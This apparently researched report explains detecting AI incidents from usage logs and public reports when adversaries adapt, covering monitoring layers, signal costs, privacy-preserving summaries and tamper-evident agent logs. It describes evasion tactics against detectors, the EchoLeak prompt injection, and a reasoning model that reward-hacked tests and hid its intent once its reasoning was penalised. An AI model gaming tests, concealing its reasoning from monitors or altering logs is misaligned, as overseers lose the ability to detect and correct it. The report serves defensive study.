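# Detecting AI incidents from usage logs and public reports when adversaries can anticipate the detection

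## What AI incident detection is, and what an adversary can do to it

AI incident detection means finding out that an AI system has caused harm or helped someone cause it. The evidence comes from usage logs and public reports. Companies that run AI systems keep the logs, which record prompts, outputs, tool calls (actions a model takes in other software), accounts and times. Everyone else depends on public reports, such as news articles, court filings, official notices and posts by the people affected.

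In one case from the logs, a single operator in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used 29 accounts on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to produce fake Bengali news supporting the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, which a script requested in fixed batches. The company found the operation in an internal investigation and banned the accounts. It saw matching videos on several social media platforms but could not determine which channels had published the whole output.

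The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion, in the matter of Prince Global Holdings Limited, that contained AI-generated legal errors. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, use the case as their example of a well-made entry title. Their database, a non-profit public archive, draws on published documents. A court filing need not show what the lawyers asked the AI system or whether anything in its logs looked odd.

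### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The definitions used by the main public records and EU law still differ in how they treat harm that nearly happened.

The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms that count are injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. If such harm could plausibly follow but has not occurred,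 the OECD calls the event an AI hazard.

The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition. Its editors record an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment if an AI system played a real part in it. They test this by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The event need only be "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on the truth of every claim.

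The EU's AI Act defines a narrower term, "serious incident", because the reporting duty in its *Article 73* depends on it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) presents this definition alongside the others. The definition excludes near misses and covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

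Suppose scammers use a cloned voice to talk someone into a bank transfer, and a bank employee steps in before the money moves. Atherton and McGregor list this as near harm, so it belongs in their database as an incident. The OECD would call it a hazard, and under the AI Act it is not a serious incident. The faulty court motion is also an incident in the database, but none of the AI Act's four harms obviously fits it.

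The common core is an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction causes harm. California's SB 53 also counts some evasion of monitoring as an incident, even if it causes no harm. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a "critical safety incident" includes a frontier model (one of the most capable) deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the EU text, only harm triggers the duty to report. An attacker could therefore take over an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, without anyone having a serious incident to report.

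All this makes counts hard to compare. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy. The AI Incident Database had a little over 1,500 entries in July 2026, and the OECD's monitor had more than 16,600, according to a revised version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues. But a banned account may have harmed nobody, one incident may involve dozens of accounts, and the OECD's monitor also tracks hazards.

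### From event to record

Whatever the definition, detection goes through roughly the same stages. An event leaves a signal, which is an observable feature that can serve as evidence. A detector, which may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model, turns signals into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert and a person reviews it. The reviewer either drops the alert or opens a case, which gathers the related accounts and messages. If the case is confirmed, it may become an entry in a record. In the Bangladeshi operation, the event was the mass production of fake news. One signal was the format of the batches, which Anthropic lists among its indicators for the operation.

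The provider, the company that runs the model, handles these stages for its own logs. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers: fast filters that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers that recheck what the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of aggregated logs. Human investigators then take over. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they review the activity, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, feed the findings back into the classifiers, and share the findings when relevant.

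A deployer, such as a bank that builds the model into its own product, may have signals that the provider lacks, such as what happened to an output. It can run the same stages on its own logs. A regulator usually gets involved late, after a company notifies it of a case or after it opens an inquiry. A public database starts from published reports. The OECD, for example, uses language models for the first sorting of news stories.

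In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents occurred in live services, where a customer tends to notice when something breaks, but misuse often has no customer who would notice it.

Public reports can also lead investigators to evidence in logs, and logs can lead them to evidence in public. Anthropic says that it loses sight of an influence operation once the material is published, and it began one inquiry, into Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic, after a tip from outside investigators. Lyngaas (2026), *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*, describes a case where investigators started from the logs. A Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT as a diary of a covert campaign against dissidents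 abroad, and OpenAI's investigators matched the entries to traces online. One entry described faking a dissident's death with a phony obituary and pictures of a gravestone, and rumours of that death had circulated in 2023.

### The adversaries and their three powers

An adversary here is anyone who gains when others miss an incident, misread it, or believe in one that never happened. A customer who misuses an AI system wants to keep their account working. The people running an influence operation, a covert campaign to sway opinion, want their material to pass for ordinary news. A firm can be an adversary without attacking anyone, if it holds evidence of its own failure and would rather not share it. An AI agent can also be an adversary, either because an attacker has compromised it or because it misbehaves unprompted.

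What they can do comes down to reading the detection, writing its inputs and suppressing evidence.

Adversaries seldom need a leak to learn how detection works, because published rules, refusals and bans all reveal something about it. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* describes OpenAI's findings of June 2026 about operators who had studied Facebook's recommendation and reporting systems. They made backup accounts and ran their accounts separately so that the platform would not notice the coordination. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if they did, to rebuild it until they no longer did. These products were ordinary security software, not AI monitoring, but the method should work against any detector whose verdicts an adversary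 can observe.

Adding material to usage logs or public reports is easier still, because customers write their own prompts and anyone can publish. Anthropic's report describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake local news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. An Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets under seven invented bylines, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Neither operation is known to have invented an AI incident, but someone could use the same methods to do so.

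The Russian operation in the same CNA story shows that logs can also mislead. Its operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. In those cases, matching chats to public events, the method that worked on the Chinese official's diary, would link the operation to real events it did not cause.

Outsiders normally cannot delete a provider's logs, but they can suppress evidence by keeping their activity out of them. A consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Threat actors may also split up their work, using different models at different points, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. Adversaries can attack public evidence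 too. Lyngaas reports that the Chinese official's diary described using forged US county court documents to try to get a dissident's social media account taken down.

A firm has the strongest form of this power because it can choose not to report. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Their evidence is an analogy with the Biological Weapons Convention, not a count of AI incidents that firms have hidden, which would be hard to obtain.

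In outline, and for the usual case:

| Adversary | Powers over usage logs | Powers over public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing customer | Reads by trial, from refusals and bans. Writes its own prompts and account details. Suppresses only by moving work elsewhere. | Reads what developers publish about misuse. Can write posts and tips. Can rarely suppress anything. |
| Influence operation | Same as any customer. | Reads platform rules and outlets' habits. Writes articles, personas and forged papers. Suppresses through false takedown requests. |
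| Firm that prefers silence | Reads everything. Can write or alter entries. Can delete them, or never record them. | Reads the reporting rules. Writes its own account of events. Suppresses by not disclosing. |
| Compromised or misbehaving agent | Reads whatever files its access covers. Writes its outputs and tool calls. Suppresses if its permissions reach the log. | Little, unless it helps to draft or file the report; then it can write falsehoods or leave things out. |

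### What the attacks do to the numbers

An adversary with these powers can try evasion, poisoning or flooding. Evasion means changing its behaviour so that a real incident raises no alert. Poisoning means planting data that trains a detector on something false or puts a false entry in the incident record. Flooding means producing so many alerts or reports that reviewers never reach the real ones. Of the three, flooding is the least documented here. Anthropic mentions a bot for mass-reporting on Telegram that an Iranian surveillance unit built with Claude's help, but does not say what effect the bot had.

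An invented example shows the damage. A provider checks 10,000 accounts in a week, and 20 of them are really involved in incidents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 116 | 9,884 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real incidents, here 20 in 10,000 or 0.2%. Recall is the share of real incidents that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 100 of 9,980, about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: 16 of 116, about 14%. (Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is 99%. It is a useless figure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99.8%.)

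If 12 of the 16 flagged accounts work out which behavior got them flagged and change it, recall drops to 20% and precision to about 4%, while the false positive rate stays the same. The provider sees alerts fall from 116 to 104 and confirmed cases from 16 to 4, as it would if most of the misuse had stopped. The table includes a reliable count of the real incidents that nobody flagged only because its numbers are invented, and a real provider would not have that count.

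Flooding doesn't change recall. If the adversary opens 1,000 decoy accounts that do nothing harmful but trip the detector, recall stays at 80% because the 16 real cases are still flagged, but the number of alerts rises to 1,116. Reviewers who can handle 120 alerts a week, in random order, will on average reach fewer than two of the real cases in the first week. Poisoning makes the table itself inaccurate. If planted evidence persuades reviewers to mark 10 of the 16 real cases as harmless, the recorded precision on the original 116 alerts falls to 5%, and any detector later trained on those labels will be trained on 10 wrong ones.

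### Why past accuracy is a poor guide

Testing on past data means assuming that future incidents will look like old ones. That may be reasonable for malfunctions, but it is a bad assumption about people who can see what got them banned. The old cases are also a skewed sample, because they include only what earlier detection or a tip caught.

After the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic said it expected the people behind it to try new accounts, and it built detections around their behaviour. These detections would presumably do very well on the 29 old accounts, but whether they catch a new one depends on whether the operator has rewritten the script since then.

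Adversaries can also move fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* deals with companies that train their own models on Claude's outputs. One of them, the AI company MiniMax, shifted nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The proxy services that resell Claude access to these companies replace accounts as they lose them, and one proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

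Many adversaries, though, react badly or not at all. The Chinese official kept a diary on an American company's servers about a secret campaign. Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but named their institutions in the chat. For people like these, last year's detection results are probably a fair guide to next year's. But careless adversaries are the ones who get into the record, so we can't use it to estimate how many careful ones there are.

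Pustozerova and colleagues raise the same worry about incident reports. Their paper draws on input from 23 experts in universities and industry on how to report security incidents that involve AI agents. They write that an agent may manipulate logs if someone has programmed or compromised it to do so, and that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme may design attacks that don't show up in the reports. They therefore call how to ensure complete and reliable reports "an open research question". They also warn that an attacker may target a company because it must report, hoping that the report will reveal confidential information.

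This is expert judgement. The paper reports no experiment and doesn't estimate how often such attacks succeed, and its authors say that attackers have so far much preferred cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen credentials. They think established security measures from traditional systems are worth adapting. Researchers have studied attacks on forensic methods at length for traditional systems, but have hardly begun to study them for AI agents, which may change their behaviour in response to a filed report.

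## Choosing signals that are costly to fake

An adversary who learns which signals a detector uses will change the easiest ones first. A detector's builder therefore needs to know how hard each signal is to change, as well as how well it separates harmful use from harmless use today. The timing of the provider's checks also limits the choice, because some signals don't exist yet at the moment of use.

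### What each layer of monitoring can catch

Classifiers that run at the moment of use have to decide before the answer is sent, so they mostly judge a single exchange. They are the only layer that can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, and they work best when the harm is clear from the text. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed research to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity.

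Signals taken from the text of a conversation work badly when the harm lies outside that text. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange.

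Sidhu and colleagues explain that the slower classifiers that recheck flagged traffic can run heavier analysis because they tolerate delay. A reviewer at this stage can also consider context. The virus application named a military research institute as the place of work, which was part of why Anthropic investigated further even though its classifier had blocked every exchange. The weakness of this layer is that it rechecks only the requests that the first layer flagged.

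By periodically reviewing stored logs, a provider can answer questions that it couldn't answer from any single exchange. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful ends. This kind of review finds activity only after it has happened, and it is possible only if the provider has kept the data.

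Some providers also use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic extended its probes to cover the high-risk behaviours it had found there. Users can't see the model's internal activity, but they choose the words that produce it and can watch for refusals, so they can still study a probe, though less easily than a text filter.

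### Bianco's pyramid, and what AI does to it

The idea of ranking signals by how hard they are for an adversary to change comes from network security. David Bianco's blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the traces of an intrusion by how much trouble blocking them causes the attacker. File hashes, which are fingerprints of exact files, are at the bottom. Changing one byte of a file produces a new hash, so an attacker can get around the block with almost no effort. Above these come IP addresses, domain names, the traces that an attacker's software leaves on machines and networks, and then the tools themselves. Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the attacker's whole way of working, are at the top because an attacker who can no longer use them has to learn new habits.

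This ranking assumes that skilled labour is scarce. Losing a tool sets attackers back because people have to write another one. That was less of a problem for the Russian espionage group that had AI agents rebuild its malware after each detection. Anthropic says that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders" and that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders write them. Publicly available attack frameworks also give newcomers ready-made methods, so a method that used to point to a few skilled groups now points to many people.

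The change is larger still at the bottom of the pyramid. Wording is to AI use roughly what the file hash is to malware, and the adversary can use an AI model to rewrite text. One AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, and the lab then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. Rewording can also leave the substance unchanged. Later documents about the virus research described the modifications as a loss of biological function rather than a gain. The researchers may or may not have chosen those words with a classifier in mind, but a detector that relied on the phrase "gain of function" would have missed the documents.

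Operators can also disguise the style of AI-written text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operators who removed em-dashes, or told the model not to use them, so that their articles would look human-written. One Ghanaian news site published an article even though removing the em-dashes had left a garbled sentence.

The following order for AI use is a judgement drawn from the 2026 cases, not a measurement. The cheapest signals to change come first.

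| Signal | What changing it takes | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Another instruction to a model | One lab tried over 12,000 variants |
| Account and payment details | Buying, inventing or stealing another account | Alibaba lost nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool |
| Network infrastructure | Renting new servers and proxies, and keeping them apart from the old ones | A reseller shared proxies with an account farm that Anthropic had already banned |
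| Order of actions | Rebuilding the workflow | An operator working for the United Arab Emirates reused one instruction file in hundreds of sessions |
| Effects in the outside world | Giving up part of the goal, or hiding the result | A French agency's fake news sites had to publish their articles to be of any use |

Account details are a weaker signal than one might expect, because people buy and sell them. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist scanned public software containers for exposed API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model, and then rotated between the ones that worked. The attacker's traffic blended in with the traffic of the keys' owners. A detector that rates old accounts with a clean payment history as safe would have rated these as safe, because the history was genuine but belonged to the keys' owners.

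Identity checks make evasion harder, but some criminals can get past them. Anthropic can now require these checks when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It also describes a criminal who used automation to pass identity verification on exchanges and marketplaces, and who lured victims into completing real checks while he captured their verified sessions. An identity check is therefore probably a substantial obstacle for someone who needs thousands of accounts, but a small one for someone who needs three.

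Operators can easily change individual network addresses, but they share infrastructure to save money, and this sharing exposes them. A reseller that had served more than a dozen customers within days routed its traffic through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Separate infrastructure for each customer would have prevented this overlap, but it would have cost more. VPN use alone is very weak evidence, because many harmless people use VPNs.

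Bianco's argument holds up best for the order of actions, because operators who work at high volume rely on repeated routines. But a signal that is hard to change is still a poor one if harmless users share it. A Kenyan operator had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, made to look like spontaneous opinion, and used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. A detector built on that format would also flag ordinary marketers.

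Some signals that are easy to fake still work for a while because the adversary doesn't know that anyone is checking them. OpenAI describes accounts that wrote emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but prompted in Simplified Chinese, which is typical of mainland China, and mostly during mainland office hours. The operators could hide both signals with a translation step and a scheduler. A detector should not depend on such signals once they have appeared in a published report.

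Outside effects are the hardest signals for adversaries to give up, because they are usually the purpose of the activity. They can also expose activity that never touched the provider's models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of them seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so there was no output to match in the logs. The investigators linked them to a known operation through their activity on X. The accounts reposted the operation's content, and on one occasion accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours.

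Outside effects appear late and are easy to misattribute. By the time a fake article is online, some of the harm may have happened, and the Russian operators who looked for other people's incidents to take credit for were exploiting this kind of evidence. Outside effects work best as confirmation of something found in the logs, or as a reason to start searching them.

### What gave the known cases away

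The companies' own reports allow a partial check on this ranking.

| Case | Signal that exposed it | Who controlled the signal | Does the company say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's fake news sites (Anthropic) | Near-identical articles on the network's sites within three minutes | The agency | Partly. It names this as a sign of coordination, but credits wider work on the region with finding the account |
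| Political posts in Kenya (Anthropic) | A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender | OpenAI | Yes |
| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles for African media (OpenAI) | A lead from Meta | Meta | Yes, but not what Meta had noticed |
| Virus research grant (Anthropic) | A blocked request, together with the military institute it named | The user who made the request | Yes |
| Poxvirus research through a reseller (Anthropic) | Logins through proxies shared with a banned account farm | The reseller | Partly. It reports the link, but not whether this came first |
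| Posts against US data centres (OpenAI) | Unknown. Chinese prompts, VPN use and uploaded work reports helped to identify the operators | The operators | No |

Two of the six began with a tip from another company, and the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic also came to light through outsiders. An adversary can rewrite its prompts to Claude, but it can do little about signals held by others, such as OpenAI or Meta, when it doesn't know what they have. For many other cases, Anthropic says only that it found the accounts through internal investigations or detections. This is understandable, since naming a signal that still works would help the next operator, but it prevents outsiders from telling which signals contribute most to detection.

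The bigger problem is that the data include only caught cases. Suppose that 60 of 100 influence operators work in fixed batches and 40 vary their format. A detector that looks for fixed batches catches half of the 60 and one in twenty of the 40, or 30 and 2. Fixed batches then appear in 94% of the caught cases, and anyone who studies only those cases may well conclude that fixed batches are the mark of an influence operation, even though 40% of the operators never used them. The 832 banned cyber accounts are this kind of sample, because automated safeguards and investigators picked them out. Publication narrows the sample further. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse.

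These cases can therefore show that a signal has worked at least once, but not how often it fails. Outside tips are valuable partly because they include cases that the company's own detector did not select.

### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a monitor an unusually rich signal because the model may state what it is about to do and why. This matters most when the adversary is the AI system itself, but it can also help detect human misuse. In a small number of the dating-app chats that Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies, including in conversations where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that read only the replies would have had much less evidence.

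Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested how far one can rely on a model's reasoning to reveal misbehavior. They were training a reasoning model at OpenAI on programming tasks, and it had found ways to pass the tests without doing the work. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught about 95% of the systematic cheating when it could read the reasoning and about 60% when it could see only the actions.

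The researchers then trained the model using the monitor's verdict, so it lost reward whenever its reasoning looked like cheating. A little of this pressure helped. With more, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan in its reasoning, because the penalty depended on how the reasoning looked. Anyone watching the alerts would have thought the cheating was declining.

The experiment used coding tasks and a direct penalty, so it doesn't show how quickly the same thing would happen in other settings. In response, OpenAI hides the reasoning from the automated graders that score a model's work in training, so no reward depends directly on how the reasoning reads. Training could still affect the reasoning indirectly if a model that learns to write acceptable answers carries the same habits into its reasoning.

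In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had decreased in monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. If OpenAI kept to its practice of hiding the reasoning from graders with Astra, that practice is not enough to keep the signal stable from one model to the next. Suspicious reasoning is still a good reason to raise an alert, but clean reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and weaker still if training has rewarded it. A company that wants to keep the signal should use the alerts to start investigations, not to penalize the model in training.

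Deployers are in a worse position than providers to monitor a model's reasoning. Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning for customers, because rival labs had been collecting the full version to train their own models. A bank running Claude in its own product therefore monitors only a summary.

### Summarising use without exposing users

Periodic review means going through what people told an AI system, much of it private. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt to find patterns in use without staff reading conversations. A model first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, and is told to leave out personal details. Software then groups conversations whose summaries are close in meaning. A model writes a title and description for each group, also without identifying details, and the system drops groups that contain too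 few separate accounts or conversations. Another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the groups, arranged from broad to narrow.

In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic chats whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This test measured how well Clio describes usage when nobody is trying to hide it. In real use, Clio also found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio is well suited to cases like this, where the signal is repetition across many accounts.

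Grouping users with a minimum group size is badly suited to detecting a lone operator. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform was a single subscriber, and the minimum would probably have hidden him or put him into a large group of people writing telecoms software. Removing personal details can also remove useful evidence. The Iranian propagandists revealed themselves by naming their institutions, a detail that a privacy filter may take out.

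*Urania* (2025) makes this trade-off exact. It proposes a system like Clio with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can depend on any one person. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the designer picks. Suppose that the summary would mention weapons research 1% of the time if a certain user had never used the service. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, it can mention it at most 2.7% of the time if that user spends all day on weapons research. The guarantee that protects an innocent patient protects the lone operator equally well, because it makes no distinction between them. (If the limit applies to single conversations instead of whole users, somebody with many conversations can still show up.) In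 the paper's own privacy test this design held up better than a simpler pipeline modelled on Clio.

Clio has no such guarantee and relies on its series of filters. *Cliopatra* (2026) tested these filters with an attacker who plants chats designed to be grouped with a target's conversation. In trials with synthetic medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom could recover their medical history from Clio's output in 39% of cases. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. Because the patients were synthetic, the figure is not a leak rate for Anthropic's users, but the attack shows that people who can add chats to the log may be able to learn some of its contents from the summaries. Sidhu and colleagues cite similar findings about other kinds of aggregated and pseudonymised data.

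A provider that wants both privacy and detection will probably need to use summaries to find widespread patterns and, when it has a specific reason for suspicion, run a narrower search of identifiable records under tighter access rules. That search is possible only if the provider has kept the records.

### Where provider logs are empty or misleading

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves, the developer has no log of its use. A China-based researcher who built targeting software for electronic warfare ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and OpenAI notes that China's covert "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese models. If the operator used a hosted model to build the system, investigators may still be able to see how it was built. After that, they depend on evidence of its effects in the outside world.

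Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their data. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes through, but later layers of detection have no stored records to examine. The people behind the virus research normally worked through a platform that used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days, and its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. The original request seems to have come to light because it did not take the usual route. Anthropic now argues that providers can't offer advanced biological capabilities safely without some data retention and some check of users' identities. Retention would reduce confidentiality for the many legitimate customers who chose such agreements to protect it.

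When an operator spreads work over several providers, each provider sees only part of it. The virus researchers' platform used a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so the most revealing requests were the least likely to appear in Anthropic's logs. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third for pictures. Staff at the Chinese lab Zhipu switched from Anthropic's Fable to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. A fall in suspicious traffic at one provider may therefore just mean that the traffic has moved to another, and providers can find this out only through tips like the one that exposed the Kenyan operator.

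A complete log can also attribute activity to the wrong person. Over ten days, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through a network of fraudulent accounts. The customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One of them, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic's logs recorded that request under one of Moonshot's proxy accounts, so the account details described the middleman rather than the user. People can also believe they are using Claude when they are not. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold cheap "Claude" access that actually ran on a different model. If one of their customers reported an incident involving Claude, Anthropic could search its logs thoroughly and find no record of it.

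## Keeping logs complete and unaltered

Most detectors that work from logs assume that the logs are intact. *NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that rewrites terse machine log lines as plain sentences before classifying them. The paper's hypothetical attacker can create entries by using the system normally and can choose details such as file names, but the paper assumes that "the logging infrastructure's integrity is maintained". *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, an intrusion detector that uses a language model, and assumes that the logs "are not tampered". It cites five earlier systems that assume the same. It also accepts that an advanced attacker might tamper with the logs, and points to tamper-evident logging as the defence.

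Researchers who compare detectors on a public dataset can reasonably assume that the logs are complete and unaltered. A company that runs a detector has to ensure that they are. Suppose that a bank's AI agent sends 4,000 customer records to an outside address. An intruder could change the number in the log entry to 40, or delete the entry. The agent could send the records through a program that the logger doesn't monitor, so no entry is created. Or the log could accurately record the transfer of a file that the attacker had named "approved backup". Cryptography can expose alteration and deletion, but it does almost nothing about events that were never logged or entries with misleading content.

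### What an agent's log has to hold

For a chatbot, the prompt and the answer may be enough to reconstruct an incident. With an agent, the cause may lie many steps before the harmful action. Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a list of what investigators need, which comes down to roughly this:

| Element | What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Context | All the text available to the model at each step, with the origin of outside data | Which instructions the agent acted on |
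| Reasoning | Everything the model wrote while reasoning | Whether it planned the harm or misread the task |
| Tool calls | The tool, its version, the arguments and the response | What the agent did |
| Memory | Every read and every write | When a false or planted item got in |
| Delegation | The full chain from the person or agent who started the task | Who asked for the action |
| Identity | The account and permissions behind each call | Whose authority the agent used |
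| Autonomy | What the design allowed and what happened in practice | Whether a person could have stepped in |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses EchoLeak to show what goes wrong without such records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data with no action by the user. The public advisories don't show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the outputs. The paper also recommends separate logs for the filters and other code around the model, since those can fail too, and a record of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before and after use.

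There is disagreement about whether logs should include an agent's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) argues for leaving it out because its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and a provider may forbid customers to log it. These are good reasons not to make an evidence format depend on reasoning. But without it, a log can show what an agent did and very little about why, so a provider that has the reasoning should probably keep it in a restricted store.

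*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compared logging only tool calls, which is easy, with keeping fuller records in the harness, the code that runs between a model's calls and passes information in and out. The test used 240 multi-step tasks, half of them with planted faults such as an instruction with a forged source or an old approval that the agent used twice.

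| Record | Faulty runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| A standard tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Every transfer of information, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% |
| The same, with model-based checks added | 98.3% | 0% |

Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so the 98.3% does not show how well a live system would do. The poor result for tool calls also depends on their mix of faults, but it has a plausible explanation. Agents shorten their own history when it gets too long, and in one benchmark the paper cites, the shortened versions kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. If shortening removed a prohibition, a log of tool calls would show the forbidden action but not the earlier step that removed the prohibition.

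### Hash chains

Tamper-evident logging starts with a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length (32 bytes for the common SHA-256). The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that matches it. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i)

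Here m_i is entry number i and h_i is its fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small working version for AI systems. Its chain starts from a fixed value, and a checking program recomputes the chain and gives the position of the first mismatch.

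Here is a chain of four entries for the bank's agent, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters. The last column shows the chain after an intruder changes 4,000 to 40 in entry 2 and recomputes everything that follows.

| Entry | Original content | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent opens the customer file | 7c1a | 7c1a |
| 2 | 09:02 Agent sends 4,000 records to an outside address | e05b | 31d9 |
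| 3 | 09:03 Agent deletes its own copy | 92f4 | b86e |
| 4 | 09:05 Session ends | 4ad7 | 05c2 |

If the intruder changes only the text, the checker computes 31d9 for entry 2, finds e05b in the log and reports a mismatch. If the intruder also replaces e05b with 31d9, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because the logger computed its fingerprint, 92f4, from e05b. To remove every mismatch, the intruder has to replace the fingerprints of entries 2, 3 and 4. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, and the new chain is consistent. Only someone who wrote down the original last fingerprint, 4ad7, beforehand can tell that the log has changed, because it now ends in 05c2.

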